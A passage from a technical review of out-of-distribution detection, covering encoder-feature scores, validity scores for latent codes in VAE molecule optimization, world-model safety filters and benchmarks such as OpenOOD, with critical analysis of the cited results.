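| Small | 0.997 / 0.994 | 0.864 / 0.864 | 0.707 / 0.614 |
| Base | 0.990 / 0.968 | 0.923 / 0.919 | 0.797 / 0.834 |
| Large | 0.983 / 0.969 | 0.970 / 0.969 | 0.887 / 0.882 |

On near-OOD data, both scores improve with encoder size and end up almost equal. The last column uses the same near-OOD datasets as the ImageNet-200 test of Järve and colleagues, where nearest neighbors reached 0.816 on ResNet-18 features. A single Gaussian on features from the large DINOv3 reaches 0.887 without any labels. This is also higher than the best pixel-space score listed earlier for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which was 0.830.

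The resizing that inflated DiffPath's score on faces probably does not explain these results, because Barkley and colleagues shrank the CelebA portraits to 32 by 32 pixels before enlarging all images to the encoder's input size. However, their pixel-space figures repeat those of an earlier paper and match those of Rouzoumka and colleagues for the methods in both tables, so the two tables do not confirm each other.

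Larger encoders did not improve every result. On SVHN, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell slightly with each increase in size, from 0.997 to 0.983. The effect of encoder generation also varied by dataset. At the base size, moving from DINOv2 to DINOv3 raised the Mahalanobis AUROC on SVHN from 0.829 to 0.990 but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 0.952 to 0.923.

The agreement between the two scores is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the features follow a standard Gaussian, then s(z) = −z and the trace of −∇s is d, so T(z) = ‖z‖²/d, which is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by d. Barkley and colleagues describe Mahalanobis as a global detector and ReSCOPED as a local one, but the scores differ only to the extent that the features depart from a standard Gaussian. Adding nearest neighbors or a full likelihood would have tested more directly whether the choice of score stops mattering.

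The pattern was similar in text. A detector for SST, a set of movie-review sentences, had to flag sentences from other collections. With the smallest of three Qwen3 language models, which has 0.6 billion parameters, Mahalanobis scored 0.939 and ReSCOPED 0.764. With the 4-billion-parameter version, Mahalanobis scored 0.951 and ReSCOPED 0.949. The highest score was 0.965, for Mahalanobis with BERT, a much older and smaller model.

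None of these tests involved corrupted images. An encoder that produces similar features for a clear image of a truck and a blurry or noisy one is useful for classification, but a detector that relies on those features could miss the blur and noise it is meant to find.

### What each encoder detects

Neelkamal Bhuyan's *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* measures this trade-off. It fits separate diffusion models to CIFAR-10 features from DINOv2, ResNet-50 and CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. It also reports nearest-neighbor scores on the same features and results for pixel-space methods. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

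| Space | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Diffusion likelihood | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| CLIP | Nearest neighbors | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| DINOv2 | Diffusion likelihood | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| DINOv2 | Nearest neighbors | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |
| ResNet-50 | Diffusion likelihood | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbors | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.936 |
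| All three | Smallest p-value | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |
| Pixels | Projection Regret | 0.993 | 0.775 | – |
| Pixels | LMD | 0.992 | 0.607 | – |
| Pixels | DiffPath | 0.910 | 0.590 | – |
| Pixels | EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.880 | – |

The two pixel-space methods that reach 0.99 on SVHN reach only 0.61 and 0.78 on CIFAR-100, where DINOv2 features reach 0.96. With the likelihood score, however, DINOv2 drops to 0.57 on corrupted images, barely better than chance. EigenScore is an exception to the contrast between pixels and features, because it works on pixels and still reaches 0.88 on CIFAR-100.

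Bhuyan attributes the results to the encoders and proposes two measurements, both made on ID data alone, to predict them. The first, η², groups the log-likelihoods of ID images by class and gives the share of their variance that lies between classes:

η² = SS_between / SS_total

A high η² means that the model's likelihoods depend on class, which should help it detect unfamiliar classes. The other measure, Δμ, is the average drop in log-likelihood after blurring ID images and adding noise to them, and a large drop should indicate sensitivity to corruptions. DINOv2 features have a Δμ of 81 or 93, depending on whether they are rescaled first, while rescaled ResNet-50 features have a Δμ of 4,171. Across six models, η² has a rank correlation of 0.77 with the AUROC on CIFAR-100, and Δμ has a perfect rank correlation with the AUROC on CIFAR-10-C.

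The perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The six models are two versions each of three encoders, and the two versions rank ID images almost identically. With three independent encoders, a random ordering would match perfectly one time in six. Blur and noise are also among the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, so Δμ partly measures what it is meant to predict. Δμ is also a raw difference in log-likelihood, so it does not account for how much the likelihoods of ordinary images vary.

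The nearest-neighbor results cast more serious doubt on the explanation. Bhuyan describes DINOv2 as nearly blind to corruptions, because its features barely change when an image is corrupted. But nearest neighbors reach 0.867 on the corrupted images with the same encoder, so its features must retain a good deal of information about corruption that the likelihood doesn't reflect. The 0.57 therefore depends on both the DINOv2 features and the likelihood score. The choice of score also matters for ResNet-50 on SVHN, where changing it raises the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.970.

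Taking the smallest p-value across the three encoders gives an AUROC of at least 0.94 on all three tests, which no single row with complete results does. Each encoder is needed for this. Without DINOv2, for example, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 falls from 0.943 to 0.830. But nearest neighbors on DINOv2 alone beat the combination on SVHN and CIFAR-100. Bhuyan does not try combining nearest-neighbor scores, which seems the natural next step.

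With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, pixel-space methods have a clearer advantage on SVHN. LMD reaches 0.985, while nearest neighbors on DINOv2 score 0.881 and the combination drops to 0.806. When CIFAR-10 is the OOD data, nearest neighbors on DINOv2 score higher, at 0.930 compared with 0.568 for LMD.

### Where the rival figures come from

The comparison with pixel-space methods depends on figures that Bhuyan appears to have copied from other papers. The table marks missing results as not evaluated in the corresponding paper and gives no FPR95 for any pixel-space method. Its CIFAR-10 figures for the diffusion model of Järve and colleagues match those in the original paper to every digit shown.

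A copying error in the CIFAR-100 table put the results of their class-comparison loss in the row labeled as their endpoint score. The correct endpoint scores are 0.722 rather than 0.777 on CIFAR-10 and 0.781 rather than 0.755 on SVHN. With these numbers, the combination's lead grows from 0.115 to 0.170 on CIFAR-10 but shrinks from 0.051 to 0.025 on SVHN.

Copied figures can also come from different test conditions. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, Bhuyan lists an AUROC of 0.834 for LMD, while Barkley and colleagues list 0.557 for the same method and datasets. Different resizing could account for the gap, but neither paper explains it. The DiffPath figure comes from a model trained on faces, whereas the feature models were trained on CIFAR-10. Such details probably can't explain the difference on CIFAR-100 between 0.59 or 0.61 and 0.96, but smaller differences between the pixel and feature rows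 deserve little weight. Any of the pretrained encoders may also have been trained on data that overlapped with the OOD test images.

### Whether classifier features answer the right question

Li and colleagues (2025) object to this approach when the encoder is a classifier trained on the ID classes. Such a classifier learns to tell those classes apart, whereas OOD detection means determining whether an input came from the training distribution. In their example, a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an airplane if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. The features of an unusual cat photograph can also lie far from the other training features even though the photograph is ID. They argue that these errors come from the training objective, so a better distance measure cannot remove them.

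Some of Bhuyan's results fit this objection. The Mahalanobis score on a ResNet-50's features detected CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.772 when the network was trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes, but 0.282 when it was trained on CIFAR-100's classes. In the second case, a randomly chosen face usually scored as less anomalous than a randomly chosen ID image. Bhuyan attributes the drop to dividing the features among 100 Gaussians. That cannot be the only cause, because the AUROC of a score computed from the classifier's outputs alone, without Gaussians, also fell from 0.809 to 0.451.

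Other classifiers do much better. In the experiments of Järve and colleagues, nearest neighbors on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier had an average AUROC of 0.930 on far-OOD data, including digits and house numbers, which are unrelated to the classifier's task. These results show that classifier features often carry enough information to detect OOD inputs. But as Li and colleagues argue, nothing in the training ensures this, so success on one OOD dataset gives little assurance about the next.

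Even if the user of a classifier only needs to know when its predictions are unreliable, the classifier's own features can fail to show this. The airplane that the classifier confidently calls a cat has features that lie among those of ordinary cats, so neither the prediction nor the distance indicates the error.

A stronger defense is to use an encoder trained without the ID labels, such as DINOv2 or DINOv3. Its training does not push it to discard everything except the differences between cats and dogs, and the results of Barkley and colleagues suggest that such large encoders retain enough information to detect even closely related classes. Li and colleagues doubt that larger models and datasets resolve the mismatch for classifiers. The DINOv3 results show a way to avoid the mismatch, but they do not refute that doubt, because they concern a different training objective.

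Even these encoders have their own training objectives. DINOv2 is trained to produce features that stay the same when an image is cropped or recolored, on the assumption that such changes don't matter. That assumption helps in detecting unfamiliar animals but could make a detector miss images from a faulty scanner. This objection doesn't justify returning to pixels, because Li and colleagues also find fundamental limitations in detectors based on generative models.

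## Scoring a latent code that has no input

Every score so far has started from an input, but code detection starts from a latent vector alone. *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules* (2016) is the best-known case. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues trained a connected encoder, decoder and predictor on hundreds of thousands of known molecules, with the predictor estimating a molecule's chemical properties from its code. Because latent vectors are continuous, while molecules are discrete, an optimizer can follow the gradient of a predicted property through latent space and decode the vector where it stops.

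### How codes end up where the decoder had no training

This method is called latent-space optimization. Ronen, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating over-exploration in latent space optimization using LES*, describe a common version:

1. Encode some molecules with known properties and fit a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the property from the code.
2. Find the code with the highest expected improvement on the best value so far.
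3. Decode it, measure the property of the result, add both to the data and repeat.

The second step can pull the search away from the data, because expected improvement increases with uncertainty and a Gaussian process is most uncertain far from its data. Suppose the surrogate predicts that a code will fall short of the current best by 1. The expected improvement is practically zero if the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1, but 0.40 if the standard deviation is 2. The surrogate models the property and not the decoder, so expected improvement does not penalize codes that the decoder cannot handle.

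Such codes often decode to something that is not a molecule. Many models represent molecules as SMILES strings, in which letters stand for atoms and a matching pair of digits closes a ring. The string C1CCCCC1 represents a ring of six carbon atoms, but C1CCCCC2 is invalid because neither digit has a partner. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design* (2017) attributes invalid results to "dead regions" of latent space, far from any training data.

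A code can also be close to the origin, where the prior density is high, and still have no training codes nearby. Suppose a VAE has a single latent number and encodes half its training data around −0.95 and half around 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. Together these codes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, like the prior. At 0, the prior density is at its highest, 0.40, but the density of the training codes is only 0.009. At 0.95, the prior density is 0.25 and the density of the training codes is 0.66. Anyone who generates objects by sampling from the prior will often draw codes from the gap between the two groups.

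A third source of such codes is a robot's world model, which encodes camera images and learns to predict the next code from the current code and an action. The robot can plan ahead by chaining these predictions, so every code after the first is predicted rather than encoded from an image. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies how such predictions go wrong.

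### Distance, density and disagreement

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato knew of only two existing scores for codes. One is the distance from the code to a spherical shell of radius √(d−1), where d is the number of latent dimensions. Most samples from a standard Gaussian prior lie near this shell, for the reason given in the discussion of typical sets. Like the length test for flows, the score ignores direction, so it cannot detect gaps within the shell. In the one-dimensional example the radius is 0, so the empty point at 0 gets the most ordinary score possible.

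The other score is the log-density of the code under the aggregated posterior, which was used earlier to define the training region and is the average of the encoder's distributions over the training set. To save time, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato compute it from the 100 nearest training codes. This score does detect the gap at 0. But it doesn't use the decoder, which might interpolate smoothly across a gap or fail in a region full of training codes.

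Their own score measures how far several decoders disagree. Ordinary training finds one setting θ of the decoder's weights, although many other settings would fit the data about as well. They sample a set of these with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which adds noise to the training steps so that the weights keep moving among plausible settings, and they save a copy after each pass through the data. For an input x and M saved decoders, the score is

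D(x) = 1 / Σ w_m², where w_m = p(x|θ_m) / Σ_j p(x|θ_j), with low values read as OOD

Suppose five decoders all give x the same likelihood. Every weight is then 0.2, the squares add up to 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, and the score is 5, its maximum. If one decoder instead gives x a likelihood 96 times as high as each of the others, the weights are 0.96 and four times 0.01. The squares then add up to 0.9216 + 0.0004 = 0.922, and the score is about 1.08, close to its minimum of 1. Statisticians call this score the effective sample size. It also measures how much adding x to the training data would shift probability among the decoders, so the model would learn a lot from an input with a low score.

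To score a latent code, they draw images from p(x|z*), compute D for each and take the average.

Because the weights are ratios of densities, changing the input coordinates does not affect them, so the score avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density thresholds. However, the score is very sensitive to small per-pixel differences in log-likelihood, since a 96-fold difference in likelihood is only 4.6 nats, or 0.006 nats for each of the 784 pixels in a FashionMNIST image.

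The score also depends on the decoders being imperfect in different ways, so improving them could make detection worse. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato point out that perfect density models would all assign an OOD input the same low likelihood. This agreement would give the input the maximum score, and the detector would classify it as ID.

### How disagreement performs on ordinary inputs

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato first tested the score on detecting OOD inputs, using two versions of their model. One has a single encoder and samples several decoders, and the other samples encoders too. The table gives the AUROC, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) and the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 80% (FPR80). A score unrelated to the input would get about 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 on equal numbers of ID and OOD images. In the last three rows, the model trains on eight FashionMNIST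 classes and the other two are OOD. These results are averages over five choices of the two OOD classes.

| Data | Measure | Disagreement, one encoder | Disagreement, several encoders | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Typicality test | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | AUROC | 0.904 | 0.921 | 0.557 | 0.617 | 0.482 | 0.541 |
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | AUPRC | 0.891 | 0.907 | 0.564 | 0.613 | 0.502 | 0.548 |
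| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | FPR80 | 0.117 | 0.082 | 0.703 | 0.638 | 0.833 | 0.798 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 0.807 | 0.814 | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.395 | 0.293 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | AUPRC | 0.793 | 0.799 | 0.575 | 0.570 | 0.428 | 0.380 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | FPR80 | 0.331 | 0.310 | 0.634 | 0.638 | 0.859 | 0.912 |
| FashionMNIST, held-out classes | AUROC | 0.693 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.560 | 0.482 | 0.446 |
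| FashionMNIST, held-out classes | AUPRC | 0.680 | 0.668 | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.496 | 0.464 |
| FashionMNIST, held-out classes | FPR80 | 0.540 | 0.558 | 0.683 | 0.698 | 0.806 | 0.827 |

The disagreement score has the best result in every row by a wide margin. WAIC also combines five models but does much worse, so using an ensemble does not by itself explain the result. WAIC keeps the misleading part, the average log-likelihood, which the disagreement score cancels. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the WAIC models come from separate training runs rather than from sampling.

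The result for SVHN against CIFAR-10 is less impressive than it looks. In Kirichenko and colleagues' results, a pixel flow trained on SVHN separated CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.984 using only its likelihood, so the disagreement score is making up for a weakness of this particular VAE. The reverse pairing, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, is missing. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato report that their likelihoods did decently on that pairing, which is surprising because Xiao and colleagues' VAE had an AUROC of 0.193 on it. On held-out classes, the hardest and most realistic of the three tests, even the better version reaches only 0.693.

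### Ten thousand codes without labels

For codes, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato had to invent a test, because nobody had labels for arbitrary points in latent space. They trained the single-encoder version on FashionMNIST and drew 10,000 codes from N(0, 10,000·I), a Gaussian with 10,000 times the variance of the prior. They then decoded each code into 32 images and gave these to five classifiers, also trained on FashionMNIST. For each image they computed

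Q(x) = H(average of the five predictions) − average of the five entropies

where H is the entropy of a predicted distribution over classes. Q is zero when the classifiers all make the same prediction and large when they make confident but conflicting ones. After averaging Q over the 32 images, they labeled the 5,000 codes with the lowest values ID and the other 5,000 OOD.

They report that disagreement among the decoders predicted these labels significantly better than either baseline. The main text gives ROC curves for this result but not the areas under them. They call the protocol a first step, and it has several problems.

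The test codes are too far from the origin. Their variance of 10,000 means a standard deviation of 100, so they lie about 100 times as far out as samples from the prior. With 50 latent dimensions, samples from the prior have a length of about 7, while the test codes have a length of about 707, give or take 71. Even with two dimensions, only about four of the 10,000 codes would lie within twice the typical distance of the prior's samples from the origin. Practically none of the codes labeled ID are therefore near the training codes. With any sensible threshold, both baselines would flag all 10,000 codes, and they would be right if code detection is defined by the training region. The experiment measures only how the baselines rank codes that are all far outside that region. An optimizer that takes small steps from known molecules would produce quite different codes.

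The median split also labels half of the codes OOD, whatever the decoder does. Given the codes of 10,000 training images, the same rule would label 5,000 of them OOD. Codes just above and just below the median get opposite labels even when their Q values are almost identical.

The classifiers' mistakes carry over into the labels. If three classifiers are certain that an image shows a shirt and two are certain that it shows a coat, Q is 0.67. If all five label a meaningless blob "bag" with full confidence, Q is zero and the code counts as ID. Q is also zero if all five are undecided between shirt and coat in the same way. The disagreement score, which performed best, also resembles the label because both measure disagreement within an ensemble about decoded images, while neither baseline decodes anything. This may favor the disagreement score, though the two ensembles consist of different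 networks.

### Labels from checkable outputs

Molecules and formulas offer a way around classifiers, because a program can check whether a decoded string is valid. Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021), in *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, use this to test a score much like Q, but computed for the decoder instead of a classifier:

M(z) = H(average of the decoders' distributions over outputs) − average of the decoders' entropies, with high values read as OOD

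Notin and colleagues obtain the different decoders by randomly switching off units of a single trained network. Computing the entropies exactly would require summing over all possible outputs, about 10¹⁸⁵ strings of up to 120 characters from an alphabet of 35. They therefore estimate M from strings that the decoders generate, which covers the likely outputs. A simpler version that needs less computation adds up the uncertainty of each character as if the characters were independent.

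In a first test, the goal of the search was to find a formula close to a given one. Without constraints, 77% of the decoded formulas were valid. Rejecting codes with low prior density gave 76%. Rejecting codes with high decoder uncertainty raised the share to 98% and also produced better formulas. The version that needs less computation reached 96%, perhaps because the formulas have at most 19 characters.

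Molecules were harder. The search aimed for a high penalized logP. LogP measures how readily a compound dissolves in an oily solvent rather than water, and the penalized version subtracts from it for molecules that are hard to make or contain large rings. Each cell gives the share of valid molecules, followed by the best value found.

| Size of search region | No constraint | Prior density | Uncertainty per character | Uncertainty of whole string |
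|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% / 4.0 | 30% / 4.2 | 21% / 4.1 | 33% / 4.5 |
| 10 | 1% / 3.9 | 3% / 2.9 | 2% / 5.9 | 11% / 6.6 |
| 15 | 1% / 10.3 | 1% / 3.9 | 1% / 6.7 | 5% / 27.6 |

Treating characters as independent fails here, which makes sense when a digit early in a string needs a matching one much later. The full score helps at every region size, but in the largest region 95% of proposals are still invalid. The threshold is set from the uncertainty values of the training data, so it can exclude codes from the search but cannot create valid ones where there are few.

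Ronen and colleagues turned the labels into an explicit detection test. They trained 21 VAEs on formulas and molecules and added one pretrained model. For each model, they drew 500 codes from each of three sources: the training data, the prior and a wider Gaussian. They then computed how well each score predicted whether a code decodes to something valid. The paper gives 5 as the wider Gaussian's variance in one place and as its standard deviation in another, so its codes spread either 2.2 or 5 times as far as the prior's. Either way, the test covers the region that a search would explore much better than a test using codes 100 times too far out.

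Their own score, the latent exploration score or LES, uses the change-of-variables formula from normalizing flows. If one draws z from the prior and decodes it, the density of the output is p(z)/√det(JᵀJ), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the decoder's output. LES drops the prior, whose contribution was negligible in their models, and keeps the logarithm of the rest:

S(z) = −½ log det(JᵀJ), with high values read as ID

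The score is high where the decoder squeezes many codes into a small range of outputs. With two latent dimensions, a decoder that shrinks both to a tenth gives S = −ln(0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 4.6, and one that stretches both tenfold gives −4.6. The hypothesis is that training concentrates outputs around the training data, most of which are valid. The method would fail if a decoder gave the same output over a whole region, because J would be zero there and the score infinite even if the output were invalid. Ronen and colleagues never encountered a zero derivative, but they advise against using LES with a poorly trained decoder.

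The table summarizes the 22 models. The times are averages over ten models for a batch of 20 codes.

| Score | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LES | 0.93 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Probability of the decoder's most likely output | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| Decoder uncertainty (Notin and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.33 | 5.8 |
| Determinant before the final softmax | 0.78 | 0.35 | – |
| Distance to the three nearest training codes | 0.77 | 0.62 | – |
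| Prior density | 0.29 | 0.02 | – |

The three best scores depend on what the decoder does at the code, and they predict validity better than distance to the training codes does. This is the clearest evidence that code detection should use the decoder as well as the vector. LES is best or tied for best on 18 of the 22 models, though seven of those 18 are ties at two decimal places. The decoder's confidence comes within 0.02 of LES on average and takes about a tenth of the computation.

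The fourth row is a practical example of how density depends on coordinates. It uses the same kind of determinant as LES but takes the derivatives of the decoder's raw outputs, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. That change alone lowers the average AUROC from 0.93 to 0.78.

The AUROC of 0.02 for prior density means that reversing the ranking would give 0.98, close to the best result for that model. If the figures for this score are right, valid codes were usually farther from the origin than invalid ones. But Notin and colleagues found fewer valid molecules the farther out they searched. Either the training codes of these models lie farther out than samples from the prior, or the table lists the score with its sign reversed.

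A good AUROC also led to only a modest gain in valid solutions when searching. Over 30 sets of searches, ten steps of gradient ascent produced 55% valid solutions with no penalty, 59% with a penalty based on the decoder's confidence, and 62% with one based on LES. A standard optimizer that searched a whole cube of latent space reached 26%. How far the optimizer can move seems to affect validity more than which score is used as the penalty.

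### Valid is not the same as new

A search that returns only molecules from the training set has 100% validity but is useless. A rule that keeps the search close to the training codes can also discard valid new objects. In *A COLD Approach to Generating Optimal Samples*, Mahmood and Hernández-Lobato (2019) aim to find samples that are similar to the training data yet distinct from them. Tightening the constraints on their search made generated digits both better and more diverse. The search also found new molecules about as drug-like as the best ones in the training set.

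Restraining the search too much can worsen its best solutions. For one of Ronen and colleagues' formula models, stopping the search at a threshold of decoder uncertainty made every solution valid, but the 20 best averaged −1.79 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. With unrestrained gradient ascent, the 20 best averaged −0.77, but only 80% of solutions were valid. LES matched that average and raised the valid share to 88%. Notin and colleagues had found that decoder uncertainty improved both validity and quality on a similar task, so the effect depends on how the search applies the uncertainty score.

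Validity can also be too weak a requirement. Notin and colleagues repeated their search with the Junction Tree VAE, which assembles molecules from known fragments and can only produce valid ones. Without constraints, the search reached a penalized logP of 23.7, but only 1% of its top-ten molecules passed a set of filters for unstable, reactive or impractical compounds, and the best that passed scored 1.2. Requiring a high prior density raised the pass rate to 82% and the best passing score to 3.0, while limiting decoder uncertainty raised them to 89% and 7.7. Unlike the prior-based rule, the limit on decoder uncertainty let the search use codes that are unlikely under the prior without losing quality.

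This also casts doubt on the 27.6 in the earlier table, because validity there means only that the string follows SMILES grammar. Ronen and colleagues met the same problem with SELFIES, a notation in which every string describes a molecule. Every code would have been labelled valid, so they used a filter with 91 structural alerts instead. Changing the filter would change the labels and therefore the AUROC of every score.

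Images have no grammar to check, so labeling them as valid or invalid still depends on a classifier. When Notin and colleagues searched for the thickest possible digit 3, the unconstrained search led to white blobs, and they had to train a classifier to identify which images were still threes.

### Codes that a world model imagines

World models can make errors that checking the latent code alone cannot detect. Seo and colleagues trained a world model on images of a simulated car, using data in which the car never entered a dangerous region. When the model simulated the car driving into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. The predicted code and the image it decodes to are both ordinary, but the transition is wrong because no real car could make it.

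Their detector therefore scores the current code together with the action. Several networks each predict a Gaussian distribution for the next code, and the score is the entropy of the mixture of these Gaussians minus the average of their entropies. This is the same construction as in Q and M, with a form of entropy that has an exact formula for this mixture. Subtracting the average removes uncertainty that all the networks share, such as noise in the car's motion, and leaves their disagreement.

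The simulator provides the car's true position and which states are safe, so labels are available. In the table, each score feeds into a safety rule, and the columns show how well that rule classifies states. Balanced accuracy is the average of the other two columns.

| Score | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the code | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
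| Density of the code and action | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Spread of the predicted averages | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Disagreement | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Scoring the latent code alone by its density misses 44% of unsafe states. Including the action in the score avoids most of these misses, and the choice between density and disagreement then matters much less. The table reports errors for the final safety rule rather than for OOD detection itself, so part of each error may come from how the rule was trained.

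The ranking was less clear in a harder simulation, where a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack without toppling the top one. The robot failed in 41% of attempts without a safety rule, 30% with a rule that ignored OOD predictions, 24% with density and 20% with disagreement. Using the spread of the averages lowered failures to 18%, but the robot then ran out of time in 28% of attempts, compared with 8% for disagreement.

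Outside a simulator, nobody has labels for OOD transitions, so Seo and colleagues set the threshold from ID data alone. They use conformal prediction, which picks a cutoff high enough that a chosen share of new ID trajectories, such as 95%, will stay below it. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the detector catches any OOD transitions. They also argue that a transition above the cutoff is reliably OOD because such values are rare in ID data, but this does not follow when OOD transitions are rarer still. If 1% of transitions are OOD and the detector flags all of them along with 5% of the rest, about five of every six alarms are false.

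## What existing benchmarks test and what they leave out

Most of the AUROCs quoted so far come from dataset pairs, where a researcher trains a detector on one image dataset and checks whether it flags images from another. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato tested input detection on two dataset pairs and a set of held-out FashionMNIST classes. They chose these three tests because earlier papers had used them.

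### What one dataset pair can show

A high AUROC on a pair of datasets shows that the score ranks those two datasets correctly. If likelihood fails on the pair, as it does on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the result also shows that the new score avoids that failure. But a high AUROC doesn't show what the score depends on. For example, MNIST digits are thin strokes on a black background, while many FashionMNIST clothes fill most of the frame, so counting bright pixels alone would separate many of the images.

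Testing more images from the same pair of datasets helps little, because with 5,000 ID and 5,000 OOD images, the AUROC of an uninformative score already varies from sample to sample by only about 0.006. The choice of OOD dataset matters far more. In *DOI*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) report that likelihood had an AUROC of 0.98 for CelebA against LSUN scenes but 0.02 against SVHN.

Holding out classes comes closer to a pure semantic shift, because the ID and OOD images come from the same source and went through the same processing. However, it makes the problem smaller, with fewer classes, and the difficulty depends on which classes the experimenter removes. One of the five FashionMNIST splits holds out shirts and sneakers, but the model still trains on T-shirts, pullovers and coats, which look much like shirts at 28 by 28 pixels.

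### Ninety-two pairs

Chen and colleagues tested whether scores that did well on a few dataset pairs would also do well on many. They used 92 ordered pairs drawn from 14 image datasets, including artificial sets of noise and constant colors. CIFAR-10 against SVHN and SVHN against CIFAR-10 count as separate pairs. They included a pair only if an ordinary classifier, trained on labeled images from both datasets, could tell them apart with an AUROC of at least 0.999. Likelihood still failed on 28 of the 92 pairs.

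The table gives AUROCs averaged over all pairs. The likelihood rank compares an image's likelihood with those of the training images and flags both unusually low and unusually high values, like a typicality test.

| Score | VAE | PixelCNN | RealNVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.701 | 0.723 | 0.692 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.695 | 0.775 | 0.640 |
| WAIC | 0.746 | 0.822 | 0.837 |
| Likelihood rank, two-sided | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.897 |
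| Fine-tuning on the test image | 0.958 | 0.976 | 0.943 |
| Ratio to a model trained on the OOD data | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the existing scores performs well. An average of 0.897 is low for these pairs, because a supervised classifier separates all of them almost perfectly.

The method in the last row requires training a second model on the OOD dataset, so it is not a usable detector. But it shows that these generative models can separate the datasets when we know what the anomalies look like. The failures therefore come from not knowing the OOD distribution, as the theory of likelihood ratios predicts.

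Chen and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model for 64 more steps on shifted and rotated copies of the test image and measuring how much its likelihood improves. They acknowledge that this is very similar to likelihood regret, which other researchers published first. Fine-tuning takes about 7 seconds per image, compared with 0.36 seconds for the likelihood. They arrived at the method by studying the same 92 pairs, so its lead might shrink on new datasets.

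The study also compares scores based on the code with scores based on the input. For RealNVP, the density of the code alone averaged 0.746, compared with 0.692 for the full likelihood and 0.625 for the volume term. For the VAE, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the part of the ELBO that depends only on the code, averaged 0.529, compared with 0.693 for reconstruction. Scoring the code instead of the input therefore improved detection slightly for RealNVP but worsened it considerably for the VAE.

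Scores from a ResNet classifier were no more dependable. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.830, but that includes 0.982 for SVHN against CIFAR-10 and 0.382 for Omniglot (handwritten characters) against FashionMNIST.

Because of its rule for including pairs, the study tests far-OOD detection broadly but doesn't test near-OOD detection. A score could average 0.99 on these pairs and still do little better than chance at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

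### OpenOOD

Yang, Wang and colleagues, in *OpenOOD* (2022), tried to replace the comparisons that researchers design for their own papers with a common benchmark suite. They complained that some papers report results only on datasets where their method does well, that some test sets are saturated, with scores above 0.99, and that researchers prepare images differently even when they use the same dataset.

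The first version has nine benchmarks. Four use a whole dataset as ID data and other datasets as OOD data, and four hold out some classes of a dataset as OOD data. The ninth is MVTec-AD, a set of industrial photographs with 3,629 images for training and validation and 1,725 for testing. Its anomalies are defects such as scratches. The suite implements 35 methods, 22 from research on OOD detection and the rest from neighboring fields.

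MVTec-AD shows how much the ranking of methods can depend on the kind of anomaly. DRÆM, which reconstructs an image and uses a second network to compare the reconstruction with the original, had an AUROC of 0.970 on MVTec-AD's industrial defects but averaged only 0.672 on the held-out-class benchmarks. DeepSVDD fell from 0.908 to chance level (0.509).

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, revised the suite and extended it to 40 methods. Its four standard benchmarks are as follows.

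| ID data | Near-OOD data | Far-OOD data | Main classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | ResNet-18 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | ResNet-18 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ResNet-18 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ResNet-50, ViT, Swin |

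Many earlier papers had tuned their detectors on the test images, so in the revision Zhang and colleagues set aside separate validation images whose classes do not appear among the OOD test classes. They also trained each of the smaller classifiers three times instead of once. CIFAR-100 is a good near-OOD set for CIFAR-10 because both come from the larger Tiny Images collection, which keeps the covariate shift small.

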